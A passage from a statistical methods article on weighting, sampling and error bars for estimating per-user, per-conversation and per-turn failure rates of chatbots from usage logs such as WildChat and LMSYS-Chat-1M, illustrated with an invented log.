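Weighting works by undoing the selection probabilities. Suppose an analyst wants the total of some quantity $y$ over a whole log and draws $n$ units, where each draw picks unit $j$ with probability $p_j$. The *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator* divides each sampled value by its probability and averages:

$$\hat Y=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in\text{sample}}\frac{y_j}{p_j}$$

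A unit that is twice as likely to be picked counts half as much each time, so the estimate is right on average. The formula assumes sampling with replacement, where the same unit can be picked more than once.

The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* handles sampling without replacement. It adds up $y_j/\pi_j$ over the sampled units, where the inclusion probability $\pi_j$ is the chance that unit $j$ is sampled. Suppose an evaluator judges the complete records of all ten heavy users in the invented log and of 30 randomly chosen light users. The inclusion probability is 1 for heavy users and 1/3 for light users, so each sampled light user counts as three. If the records show the typical failure rates of 5% for light users and 1% for heavy users, the weighted sum is 3 × 30 × 5% + 10 × 1% = 4.6, and dividing by 100 users gives a per-user rate of 4.6%.

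An evaluator who has drawn random turns instead of users can reach the same figure. If a user sent $N$ turns, giving each of them a weight of $1/N$ makes that user's weights add up to 1, as *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* explains for patients in clusters. In the invented log, each light user's turn gets a weight of 1/2 and each heavy user's turn a weight of 1/80:

$$\hat R_{\text{user}}=\frac{9\times\frac12+8\times\frac1{80}}{180\times\frac12+800\times\frac1{80}}=\frac{4.6}{100}=4.6\%$$

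For the per-conversation rate, the weight is $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of turns in the conversation. The weighted failures total 9/2 + 8/8 = 5.5 and the weights total 190, so the rate is 2.9%. The per-turn rate needs no weights.

This calculation divides by the sum of the weights, which makes it a *Hájek estimator*. The two earlier estimators divide by the known number of users instead, and they can give absurd results with small samples. Suppose the model failed on every turn, and three of ten randomly drawn turns came from light users, when the expected number is 1.8. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimate of the per-user rate would be 156%. The Hájek estimate would be 100%, because its numerator and denominator contain the same weights. The Hájek estimator is slightly biased in small samples, but it is nearly always the better choice for a failure rate. Dobi and colleagues use a ratio of this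 kind at Pinterest.

$N$ has to be the user's number of turns in the whole log, not in the sample. In 1,000 random turns from a service with millions of users, almost everyone appears once, so weights based on the sample would all be close to 1 and the result would essentially be the per-turn rate.

Weights also can't represent people who never appear in the log, a problem discussed in the section on heavy users. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) makes the same point about clusters with no observed members.

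### What weighting costs

Unequal weights waste some of the sample. A common measure of the loss, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

By the size-bias formula, a random turn comes from an $N$-turn user with probability $N f(N)/m$, where $m$ is again the mean number of turns per user. With weights of $1/N$, the average weight in the sample is therefore $1/m$, and the average squared weight is $E[1/N]/m$. Dividing the square of the first by the second gives the fraction of the sample that remains:

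$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}=\frac{1}{m\,E[1/N]}$$

In the invented log, $m$ is 9.8 and $E[1/N]$ is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/80 = 0.451. Their product is 4.42, so 1,000 random turns are worth only 226. Of those 1,000 turns, about 184 come from light users, who make up 90% of the people in the average. The other 816 describe the remaining 10%. (This assumes that the service has the invented log's pattern of use but far more users, so that two sampled turns rarely come from the same person. A later section deals with samples in which they often do.)

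Seaman and colleagues' review gives the same formula for independent outcomes. If half the clusters have one member and half have four, the weighted estimate is 64% as efficient as the unweighted one. This loss brings no benefit when cluster size is unrelated to the outcome. The review describes a test for such a relationship that compares the weighted and unweighted estimates, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. With 1,000 random turns from a service like the invented one, the test would miss the 2.9-point gap about a third of the time.

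Evaluators who can choose how to draw the sample can avoid much of the loss. The table compares four ways of picking 1,000 turns to judge. For each rate, it shows how many equally weighted turns each sample is equivalent to.

| How the evaluator draws 1,000 turns (invented log) | Per-user rate | Per-conversation rate | Per-turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random turns | 226 | 641 | 1,000 |
| Random conversations, one turn from each | 578 | 1,000 | 748 |
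| Random users, one turn from each | 1,000 | 331 | 149 |
| Users in proportion to the square root of their turns, one turn from each | 713 | 949 | 598 |

A sample designed for one rate can give a poor estimate of another. The square-root draw is a good compromise for an evaluator who wants to report all three rates from one set of judged replies. Similarly, in Pinterest's system, Dobi and colleagues draw items with probability proportional to $C^\nu$, where $C$ is the number of views, and can choose a $\nu$ between 0 and 1 to keep the weights from varying too much. The choice of $\nu$ does not bias the estimate, because the estimator divides by the probabilities actually used.

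Pinterest also multiplies the sampling probability by a model's estimate of how likely an item is to break a policy. In three policy areas, this made the share of violating items in the sample 6 to 11.4 times as high as sampling by views alone, and the weights again remove the distortion. A chatbot developer could combine such a risk score with the square-root draw.

The system draws its sample in one pass through the data. It gives each item a random number $U$ between 0 and 1, computes $-\log(U)/w$, where $w$ is the item's sampling weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. It also stores each sampled item's views by country, surface and other categories, so that the same sample can be used to answer many questions later. For a usage log, the equivalent is to store each sampled turn's sampling probability, its conversation's length, and the user's total number of turns and conversations.

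### Drawing users first

An evaluator can estimate the per-user rate without weights by picking users at random and judging one random turn from each. For the invented service, this gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 1,000 random turns weighted by $1/N$. The method adds no bias, but it needs a list of users rather than a stream of messages.

An evaluator can't estimate the share of users affected from one turn per user, because someone whose sampled turn is fine may have had a failure in another. Estimating that share requires judging all of each sampled user's turns from the period. Users of the invented service average 9.8 turns each, so 1,000 judgments cover only about 102 users, and the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points.

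*Within-cluster resampling*, which Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg published in 2001, is a related method from biostatistics for records that are already complete. The analyst picks one observation at random from each cluster, analyses these observations as if they were independent, repeats the process many times, and averages the results. In *multiple outputation*, which builds on this method, the analyst calculates the variance by subtracting the variance between the repeated estimates from the average of their estimated variances.

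Suppose the 17 failures in the invented log happened to 17 different users. A single round of resampling uses 100 turns and has a standard error of about 2.1 points. After many rounds it falls to 1.4 points, because the rounds together use all 980 turns.

Resampling is unnecessary for a plain failure rate, because the average over all possible rounds exactly equals the rate weighted by $1/N$. Resampling is more useful for methods designed for one observation per person. For example, an analyst could pick one vote from each visitor to a model-comparison site, fit a Bradley–Terry ranking, and repeat. Resampling, like weighting, has to start from the full log.

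### Weighted regression

Evaluators may also want to know how failures depend on factors such as the topic or language of a request. Williamson and colleagues proposed *cluster-weighted regression* for such questions in 2003. It weights each observation by one over its cluster's size and otherwise ignores the grouping when estimating the coefficients. Seaman and colleagues note in their review that it is equivalent to within-cluster resampling in large samples and needs much less computation. With users as clusters, the method estimates the relationship for a typical turn from a typical user.

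More elaborate regressions can estimate the wrong average. Many standard methods model the similarity between observations in a cluster, which changes how much weight each cluster gets. According to the review, when cluster size is related to the outcome, the result in general matches neither the average over all members nor the average over clusters. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* therefore recommends methods that treat observations as independent when estimating the effect and account for clustering only in the standard errors.

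Weights of $1/N$ also don't guarantee a fair comparison between topics. Suppose that in a longer log of the invented service, programming makes up 10% of each light user's turns and half of each heavy user's, and that topic makes no difference to any user's failure rate. The weighted failure rate is still 3.6% for programming and 4.8% for everything else, because heavy users, who see fewer failures, account for a larger share of the programming than of the other topics.

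Huang and Leroux's double weighting solves this by dividing each turn's weight by the number of turns the same user wrote *on the same topic*. Each user then counts once per topic, and both rates come out at 4.6%. The method only works if every user has written about both topics. A variant for incomplete records uses the expected number of turns instead, but Seaman and colleagues show that it describes a hypothetical population in which every user has written about every topic.

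### Caps, exclusions and trimmed weights

A cap keeps at most $k$ randomly chosen turns from each user and counts them equally. Each user's influence is proportional to the smaller of $k$ and their number of turns, $N$, so the result lies between averaging over users and averaging over turns. In the invented log, a cap of 80 leaves the rate at 1.7%. A cap of 10 gives 3.6%, a cap of 5 gives 4.1%, and a cap of 2 gives the per-user rate of 4.6%. The covariance formula gives the remaining bias if $N$ is replaced by the capped number of turns.

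Caps are common in research on differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. The less one person can contribute, the less noise the statistic needs. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) aims to estimate the average over all records, which corresponds to the per-turn rate. Discarding heavy users' records biases that estimate, but the same cap reduces bias when the target is a per-user rate.

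*Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) studies a cap followed by a correction and finds that the remaining bias depends on how much users differ. A lower cap is safe when users are similar, as the covariance formula also implies.

Removing heavy users altogether does not estimate a per-user rate for everyone. Dropping users with more than five conversations from the invented log gives 5.0%, the rate for light users only. An evaluation built this way would also miss any failure that only heavy users meet. Removal is a reasonable way to clean shared networks out of a log. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* did this with a limit of 161 conversations, the largest number that at least ten WildChat addresses had reached.

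Trimming limits the weights instead of the data. In the invented log, a light user's turn has 40 times the weight of a heavy user's. Limiting the ratio to 10 raises the effective sample size from 226 to 367 but lowers the estimate to 3.8%, because each light user now counts a quarter as much as a heavy user. Pinterest's softened probabilities don't shift the estimate this way, because they change which items enter the sample and the weights still fully correct for that change.

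The table compares these methods for 1,000 judged turns from the invented service. The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the variance.

| Method | Estimate, on average | Bias against the per-user rate, in points | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random turns, unweighted | 1.7% | −2.9 | 2.9 |
| Random turns, weights of 1/N | 4.6% | 0 | 1.4 |
| Random turns, weights trimmed to a ratio of 10 | 3.8% | −0.8 | 1.4 |
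| Random turns after a cap of 10 per user | 3.6% | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| Random turns after dropping heavy users | 5.0% | +0.4 | 0.8 |
| Random users, one turn each | 4.6% | 0 | 0.7 |

Dropping heavy users does well here only because they are a tenth of the users and their failure rate is four points lower. Trimming gives about the same typical error as full weighting at this sample size, but does worse as the sample grows. With 10,000 judged turns, the typical error falls to 0.5 points with full weights but only to 0.9 with trimmed weights and 1.0 with the cap, because trimming and capping leave bias that a larger sample doesn't remove. Both methods suit small samples with a few extreme weights, and an evaluator who uses either should publish the limit and the result without it.

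## Correcting when identities or full lengths are missing

The weights in the last section require the length of each sampled turn's conversation and the total number of turns its author wrote. Many logs lack at least one of these numbers. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, WildChat has only hashed IP addresses, and every log cuts off conversations at the edges of its collection period. An evaluator can estimate some of the missing information and put limits on the effect of the rest.

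### Lengths without identities

Suppose an evaluator draws random turns and knows how long each turn's conversation was, but nothing about who wrote it. The plain average of those lengths is too high. In the invented log it is 6.9 turns, although the average conversation has 5.2. The average of one over the length gives the right answer. If $f(\ell)$ is the share of conversations with $\ell$ turns, a random turn comes from such a conversation with probability $\ell f(\ell)/E[L]$, so

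$$E_{\text{turn}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\right]=\sum_\ell\frac{1}{\ell}\cdot\frac{\ell f(\ell)}{E[L]}=\frac{1}{E[L]}$$

The lengths cancel and the shares $f(\ell)$ add up to 1, so the estimate of the mean length is the *harmonic mean* of $L$, which is one divided by the average of $1/L$. In the invented log, 18.4% of turns come from 2-turn conversations and 81.6% from 8-turn ones. The average of $1/L$ is 0.184/2 + 0.816/8 = 0.194, so the estimated mean length is 1/0.194, or 5.2 turns.

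David Cox studied this estimator in 1969. Weighting each sampled turn by $1/L$ also recovers the whole distribution of lengths, including the 47% share of two-turn conversations. Gill and Wellner, in *Large sample theory of empirical distributions in biased sampling models*, give the estimator's precision, which depends on the average of $1/L$ across all conversations. For 1,000 random turns from the invented service, the standard error is 0.12 turns. Every conversation has at least one turn, so no weight can exceed 1. Measuring length in seconds is riskier, because a few conversations that last almost no time would get enormous weights.

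The officials in Rao's Moroccan example could have applied the same correction to their hotel interviews. The correction works for conversations but not for users, so an evaluator without identities can estimate only the per-conversation rate.

### Combining two kinds of sample

Evaluators sometimes have both a random sample of turns, perhaps from safety monitoring, and a smaller random sample of conversations. Long conversations are more common in the first sample and short ones in the second, so using both gives a better estimate of the distribution of conversation lengths than using either alone. Vardi (1982), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Presence of Length Bias*, derived the maximum likelihood estimate for this case, which is the distribution of lengths that makes the two samples together most probable.

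Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the pooled observations are random conversations and the rest are random turns, and let $\mu$ be the true mean length. Length $x$ then turns up in the pool with probability $f(x)\left[\lambda+(1-\lambda)x/\mu\right]$. To undo this, the evaluator gives each observation a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)\,x/\mu}$$

The formula contains the unknown $\mu$, so the evaluator starts with a guess, computes the weights, takes the weighted mean length as the next guess, and repeats until the value stops changing.

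Suppose 20 random conversations from the invented service include 8 short and 12 long ones, for a mean of 5.6 turns. Of 80 random turns, 16 come from short conversations and 64 from long ones, for a harmonic mean of 5.0. Starting from a guess of 6, the combined estimate moves to 5.23, then 5.18, and settles at 5.17. The true mean is 5.16. The same weights apply to anything recorded about a conversation, such as its failure rate.

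*Empirical Distributions in Selection Bias Models* (Vardi, 1985) extended the method to any number of samples with known selection rules. The extended method works only if the samples overlap enough, which the analyst can check by drawing a graph. Each sample is a point, and an arrow runs from sample A to sample B if B contains an observation that A's rule could also have selected. The estimate exists and is unique if every point can be reached from every other by following the arrows.

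A sample of conversations with up to four turns and another of longer ones would fail this test. Each shows the distribution within its own range, but the ranges don't overlap, so the analyst can't tell how common short conversations are compared with long ones. Adding a third sample from the whole log would solve this. Gill and Wellner show that the estimated shares of short and long conversations then depend only on the third sample, however many conversations the first two contain.

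### Conversations cut off by the collection window

If collection stops before a conversation ends, the recorded length is too short. Statisticians call this *right censoring*. Suppose collection of the invented log had cut off 40 of the 100 long conversations after their fourth turn. The average recorded length would be 4.3 turns. Leaving out the 40 incomplete conversations would give 4.4, which is hardly more accurate.

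The *product-limit estimator* from survival analysis uses each conversation for as long as it is in view. If $n_j$ conversations are in view at turn $j$ and $d_j$ of them end there, the estimated share that continue beyond turn $k$ is

$$\hat S(k)=\prod_{j\le k}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

In the example, 90 of 190 conversations end at turn 2. The 40 with unknown outcomes after turn 4 are removed from the count at that point but not treated as finished. The other 60 all end at turn 8. An estimated 47% of conversations therefore have two turns and 53% have eight, so the mean is again 5.2.

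The method assumes that the cut-off has nothing to do with how much longer a conversation would have lasted. It also requires knowing which conversations had ended. Chat logs rarely record that, because a user can return to an old conversation at any time, so an evaluator has to choose a rule, such as treating a conversation as finished after 30 days of silence. If a service stops every conversation at ten turns, no estimator can show how long people would have continued.

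*Left truncation* causes the opposite problem at the start of the window. A conversation that began earlier appears in the log only if it lasts until the window opens, so long conversations are over-represented. Suppose the log contained all 190 conversations from their first turn, plus 40 long ones that had already passed turn 4 when collection began. The plain average would be 5.7 turns. The product-limit estimator corrects for this too if each of the 40 joins the count only from turn 5. The estimate at turn 2 then still uses 90 endings among 190 conversations, and the mean is 5.2. Woodroofe's *Estimating a Distribution Function with Truncated Data* analyses estimators for such data, assuming that a unit's lifetime is independent of the point at which observation could begin.

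A log can also end before a user's activity does. Hicke and Tomlinson note that their Copilot data end on an arbitrary date, so they cannot tell which users had stopped for good.

### When use is growing

The estimator for late entry requires knowing how far each conversation had progressed when observation began. If the log doesn't record this, an analyst can instead make an assumption about when conversations start. *Nonparametric Estimation under Length-Biased Sampling and Type I Censoring* (de Uña-Álvarez, 2004) explains that a survey of conversations in progress at one moment yields a length-biased sample if their starting times are spread evenly. Under that assumption, an operator who lists all conversations open at noon on Monday and follows each to its end could weight each one by one over its duration. For length-biased samples with incomplete conversations, *Nonparametric Estimation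 in Renewal Processes* (Vardi, 1982) provides an algorithm, and *Nonparametric estimation of a distribution function under biased sampling and censoring* (Mandel) provides a simpler one that covers many other forms of bias.

Growth breaks the assumption. A conversation lasting $D$ days is open on Monday if it began within the previous $D$ days. If the number of new conversations grows at a rate $g$ per day, its chance of being in the list is proportional to

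$$\int_0^D e^{-ga}\,da=\frac{1-e^{-gD}}{g}$$

Without growth, this is $D$. With growth, it is smaller than $D$ for long conversations because fewer conversations were starting when they began, so weights of $1/D$ overcorrect. Suppose half of all conversations on a companion app last 10 days, the other half last 100, and the number of new ones doubles every 100 days. Weighting by $1/D$ would then give an estimated mean duration of 48 days, when the true mean is 55.

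The error is negligible for chats that finish within an hour, since use hardly grows in that time. Growth also doesn't affect random turns from a complete log, because the $1/L$ weights depend only on counting. But an evaluator who wants to know how long *users* stay with a service should record when each one joined, because users may stay for months and few services have had steady use.

### When an address is not a person

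In WildChat, one person can appear under several hashed addresses, and several people can share one. Weighting each turn by one divided by the total number of turns from its address therefore gives too much influence to people with several addresses and too little to people who share one.

Suppose address $a$ has $n_a$ turns in total, of which person $i$ wrote $n_{ia}$. The weights on that person's turns add up to

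$$v_i=\sum_a\frac{n_{ia}}{n_a}$$

instead of 1. If a person's failure rate $p$ is the same at every address, the covariance formula gives the error in the per-user rate as $\mathrm{Cov}(v,p)/E[v]$. A person who has three addresses to themselves gets a weight of 3. People who share one address have a combined weight of 1, divided among them in proportion to how much they write.

Splitting therefore moves the estimate towards the people whose addresses change most. Those are probably heavy users, who have more occasions to connect from somewhere new. If so, the estimate moves back towards the per-turn rate. Merging moves the estimate away from the people who share an address, which takes it further from the per-turn rate if they are mostly heavy users, as in a software company, and closer to it if they are mostly light users, as in a library.

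| Invented log | Addresses | Estimated per-user rate |
|---|---|---|
| One address per person | 100 | 4.6% |
| Each heavy user has three addresses | 120 | 4.0% |
| Each conversation has a new address | 190 | 2.9% |
| The ten heavy users share one address | 91 | 5.0% |
| Half the light users share one address | 56 | 4.3% |
| Each heavy user shares an address with five light users | 50 | 4.3% |

Researchers have tried to correct both errors. Gupta and colleagues merged addresses that had sent similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. They warn that this method can wrongly combine strangers who use the same template. It will also miss people who change both their address and their subject. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) instead identified users by address together with the headers that a browser sends with each request. This can separate colleagues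 on one network, but it counts a person who uses both a phone and a laptop as two users.

Writing style might also help link conversations by the same person. *PromptPrint* (2026) tests whether prompts can be matched to the users who wrote them, using 20 prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users. But its labels come from the same hashed addresses, so it can't measure how often those addresses misidentify users. Better matching would also make it easier to identify people who agreed to share their chats anonymously.

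An evaluator can compute the per-user rate under each definition of a user. Similar rates would be reassuring only if the definitions misidentify users in different ways.

### Similar prompts as a stand-in for users

Without addresses, an evaluator can count each group of near-identical prompts once, as if one person had written them all. As with red-team prompts, this works best when scripts sent the prompts. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports one template that appears in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. In *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights*, removing near-duplicates cut about 990,000 conversations to 520,000.

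Many people also send the same prompt independently. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 135,634 votes from LMArena and found 205 versions of the question of how many r's are in "strawberry", which they attribute to many users testing models. The data also include more than 1,000 simple greetings. Grouping by text would count hundreds of people as a handful.

The method also doesn't correct for most ordinary heavy users. In the invented log, if all 190 opening messages were different, every group would contain one conversation and the result would still be the per-conversation rate of 2.9%.

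### Adjusting to outside totals

An evaluator may know how active a service's users are from some other source, such as a company's published figures. *Post-stratification* uses this knowledge. The evaluator sorts the sample into groups, calculates the failure rate in each, and averages the rates using the groups' known shares of the population:

$$\hat R=\sum_g W_g\,\bar y_g$$

Here $W_g$ is group $g$'s share of all users and $\bar y_g$ is the group's failure rate in the sample. Suppose the evaluator of the invented log knows only that 90% of users are light and whether each sampled turn came from a light or a heavy user. The formula then gives 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 1% = 4.6%.

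The method assumes that the outside shares are right and that the sampled turns in each group represent the group's users. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used post-stratification to estimate how much of the web AI has written, with exact page counts for some groups and estimates for others. In a chat log, the second assumption fails if use varies within a group, because the group's heaviest users still dominate its rate. The covariance formula gives the remaining bias. Hicke and Tomlinson avoided this problem by averaging within each user before averaging over a group. Their sample was deliberately unbalanced, but weighting it by the true number of Copilot users at each level of activity would give a per-user average for the whole service.

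Narrower groups leave less bias but contain fewer people. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026) describes how one company manages this trade-off. The company sets the boundaries between groups before the analysis, rejects results if any group has fewer than 50 users, and always shows the unadjusted figure too. The paper advises against using the method for experiments about the heaviest users, because the adjustment reduces their influence.

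Researchers have used post-stratification in language-model evaluation to adjust for question difficulty rather than user activity. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in different styles, but the rewriting failed more often at some difficulty levels than at others. To restore the original mix of difficulty, it grouped questions by models' average performance on them and weighted each group by its share of the original benchmark.

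Sometimes the outside source gives separate totals for activity and topic but not for their combinations. *Raking* adjusts the weights to match the activity shares, then the topic shares, and repeats both steps until the weights stop changing. This matches each set of totals but not necessarily the combinations. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) raked a collection of invented people to official statistics on three characteristics. Each characteristic then matched almost exactly, but the combined distributions still differed, with the distance between them falling from 0.0181 to 0.0073.

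Raking also changes little when the sample's totals are already nearly right. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), the shares in panels of simulated survey respondents were at most 5.4 points off, and raking moved the average score by at most 0.15 points. In a usage log, by contrast, heavy users' share of the turns can be many times their share of the users.

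### Weighting a public log towards production traffic

Public logs differ from commercial services in more than activity and topic, and *density-ratio weighting* can adjust for many differences at once. Let $p(x)$ be how common a message with characteristics $x$ is in the public log and $q(x)$ how common it is in the commercial service. Each public message gets the weight $q(x)/p(x)$. Tutoring makes up 10.2% of ChatGPT conversations and about 7% of WildChat's, so weighting on tutoring alone would give a WildChat tutoring conversation a weight of about 1.5 and any other conversation 0.97.

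For long texts, an analyst can train a classifier to distinguish production messages from public log messages. If the samples are the same size, the ratio is the classifier's probability that a message came from production divided by its probability that it came from the public log.

The production sample determines which rate this method estimates. If the sample consists of random turns, the weighted public log estimates the service's per-turn rate, including the influence of its heavy users. A developer who wants the per-user rate should first draw one turn from each production user, then weight the public log to resemble that sample.

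The method assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of messages differs but the chance of failure for a given kind of message does not. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that most work also assumes that the ratio has an upper limit or that the analyst knows the ratio exactly. Neither of these further assumptions is safe here. After matching chat collections on topic, purpose and length, Suh and Chang could still tell most pairs apart with a classifier, so the collections differ in ways that those labels don't capture.

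Recent studies have begun to apply such weights to language models, with mixed results. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) reweighted questions on clinical knowledge to resemble questions on college medicine. The resulting comparisons between models closely matched those from the college medicine questions. These two subjects are much more alike than WildChat and ChatGPT are.

Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, ran a harder test on Chatbot Arena. They trained a model to predict preferences from the verdicts of AI judges, then estimated how well it would predict human votes in a later period without looking at those votes. Their measure was the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Their weighted and corrected estimate was 0.848, with a 95% interval from 0.814 to 0.881. The AUC on the actual votes was about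 0.81, just below the interval. The uncorrected estimate, about 0.80 by their figures, was closer. They caution that the estimate and the check measure slightly different things. The correction did much better on census data about income, where it reduced the discrepancy from 0.148 to 0.011.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines density ratios with inexpensive scores from AI judges to reduce the number of human labels needed. Its proofs cover scores weighted to match deployment, but its experiments cover only unweighted scores for separate subjects and difficulty levels. Such methods are hard for outsiders to test on real traffic. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that models tend to do worse as users' prompts move away from the models' training data,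 but few public datasets record both the user and the date.

### Users and tasks that never appear

All these methods require *overlap*, meaning that everything in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the log. Website navigation made up 5.3% of Copilot conversations at the start of Hicke and Tomlinson's study and 1.7% at the end, but WildChat users almost never attempted it. If one WildChat conversation in 10,000 involved website navigation, matching the lower Copilot figure would give each of those conversations a weight of 170, and a single unusual one could change the overall score. If WildChat had none, reweighting could not make up for their absence.

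When a log has no data resembling some of the production traffic, an evaluator can still calculate limits on the true failure rate. Suppose the weighted failure rate from the log is 1.7%, but 5% of production traffic has no counterpart there. The failure rate in that 5% could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the true overall rate lies between 1.6% and 6.6%. An evaluator who reports only the weighted figure is assuming that the missing traffic behaves like the rest.

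### A sensitivity calculation for a log without identities

The covariance formula also shows how far the per-user rate could be from the rate in a log without identities. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between how much people use the service and their failure rates, and let $c$ be the standard deviation of those failure rates divided by their average. Rearranging the formula gives

$$R_{\text{user}}=\frac{R_{\text{log}}}{1+\rho\times\mathrm{CV}\times c}$$

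where $R_{\text{log}}$ is the per-turn rate if CV describes turns per user, or the per-conversation rate if it describes conversations. In the invented log, $\rho$ is −1, the CV of turns is 2.39 and $c$ is 0.26, so the formula turns 1.7% into 4.6%.

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the moderation filter flagged 54,427 of the million conversations, or 5.4%. An evaluator might want to know what share of the average user's conversations it flagged. If each address counts as a user, the published total of 210,479 addresses is enough to bound that share. It is close to zero if a single address sent all the flagged conversations, and 54,427 / 210,479, or 26%, if each flagged conversation came from a different address that sent nothing else.

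Assumptions about how unequal users' activity is narrow this range. On Chatbot Arena, the top 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, which implies a CV of at least 2.1. In WildChat, the conversation counts of the heaviest addresses imply a CV of at least 5. The table assumes that the spread of users' rates equals their average, so $c$ is 1.

| Estimated per-user rate, LMSYS-Chat-1M | Correlation −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
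|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV of 2 | 6.8% | 5.4% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| CV of 3 | 7.8% | 5.4% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| CV of 5 | 10.9% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 2.2% |

The range is 2.2% to 10.9%. Evidence from WildChat favours the lower half, because heavy users there wrote much of the fiction that the filter flagged. If the correlation is not negative, the range narrows to 2.2% to 5.4%.

The lower end of this range may still be too high. Only the product of the three unknowns matters, and the largest product in the table is 1.5. In WildChat, fiction made up 34% of conversations but 7.1% with one conversation per user, which implies a product of 3.8. If flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M were as concentrated as fiction was in WildChat, the per-user rate would be 1.1%. Zheng and colleagues counted users by address, so if they still have those records, they could calculate the actual rate and publish it without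 releasing identifiers.

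## Error bars and rare behaviours when few users supply most data

Heavy users also make a score less certain than you would expect from the number of judged turns. Someone who sends 80 turns tends to ask about similar things in a similar way, so the last few dozen replies add little information to the first few dozen. Eighty turns from 80 people would provide much more information about the service. The per-turn rate has this problem too, even though it needs no weights.

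### The design effect

$\rho$ now denotes the *intraclass correlation*, which is the correlation between the labels of two turns from the same user. It is 0 if a failure in one turn makes failure in the user's other turns no more likely, and 1 if each user's turns either all fail or all succeed. With an overall failure rate of 1.7%, a correlation of 0.05 means that users' underlying failure rates have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

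Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing*, derive what this does to precision. If a single observation has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ observations from one user has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{n}+\rho\right)$$

The first term shrinks as the user writes more, but the second does not. With a correlation of 0.05, 80 turns from one user are worth about 16 independent turns, and no number of turns from that user can be worth more than 20.

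Nie and colleagues also give the variance of an average over many users who contribute different amounts. Rearranged, it is the variance for independent observations multiplied by

$$1+\left(m(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)-1\right)\rho$$

This is Kish's *design effect* for groups of unequal size. The term $m(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)$ is the size-biased mean, which is the average number of turns sent by the user who wrote a randomly chosen turn. It appears because each turn's label is correlated with the labels of all the same user's other turns.

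This mean is 65.7 in the invented log. If users within each group also differ enough to make the correlation 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 64.7 × 0.05 = 4.2, and the 980 turns carry about as much information as 230 independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes a simpler version of the formula that uses the ordinary mean group size. That version would give a design effect of only 1.4 because it ignores how unequal the groups are.

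Real correlations can be much higher than 0.05. In two samples of eBay users, Nie and colleagues measured 0.096 for a metric resembling the rate at which people leave a search page and 0.56 for one resembling the click-through rate. Clicks are not model failures, but the effect is also large in Kireyev's refusal data, where the standard error for GPT-3.5-turbo increased 6.55-fold, corresponding to a design effect of 43.

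What matters is how often the same person appears in the *sample*, not in the log. If an evaluator draws $n$ random turns from a service with $U$ users, each sampled turn shares its author with an average of

$$(n-1)\,\frac{1+\mathrm{CV}^2}{U}$$

others. A thousand turns from a service with a million users and the invented log's pattern of use would almost all have different authors, so the design effect would be close to 1. WildChat-4.8M is different because a few addresses are so active. By Karnam and colleagues' counts, each of 100,000 random conversations would share its address with about 720 others. With a correlation of 0.05, the 100,000 conversations would be worth about 2,700.

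Nie and colleagues propose giving each user a weight proportional to $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, which minimises the variance if all users have the same underlying average. They estimate that this reduced the sample needed by up to 15% for one eBay metric and 40% for the other. But chatbot users may not share an average, and in the invented log this method would give 3.1%, which is neither the per-turn nor the per-user rate. A shared average also looks doubtful for the second eBay metric, because the average over observations and the average over users differed by 3.3 points, with standard errors of about 0.1.

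### Standard errors that allow for repeated users

An evaluator can allow for repeated users without estimating the correlation. A *cluster-robust standard error* adds up each user's deviations from the overall rate before squaring them:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sum_t (y_{it}-\bar y)\right)^2}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the label of user $i$'s turn $t$, $\bar y$ is the overall failure rate, and $n$ is the number of turns. If a user's failures are bunched together, that user's deviations from $\bar y$ add up instead of cancelling. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an equivalent formula for benchmark questions that come in groups.

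The usual formula for independent turns gives the invented log's per-turn failure rate a standard error of 0.42 percentage points, regardless of which users met the 17 failures. The clustered standard error is 0.38 points if 17 different users each met one failure, but 0.85 points if a single heavy user met all eight of the heavy users' failures.

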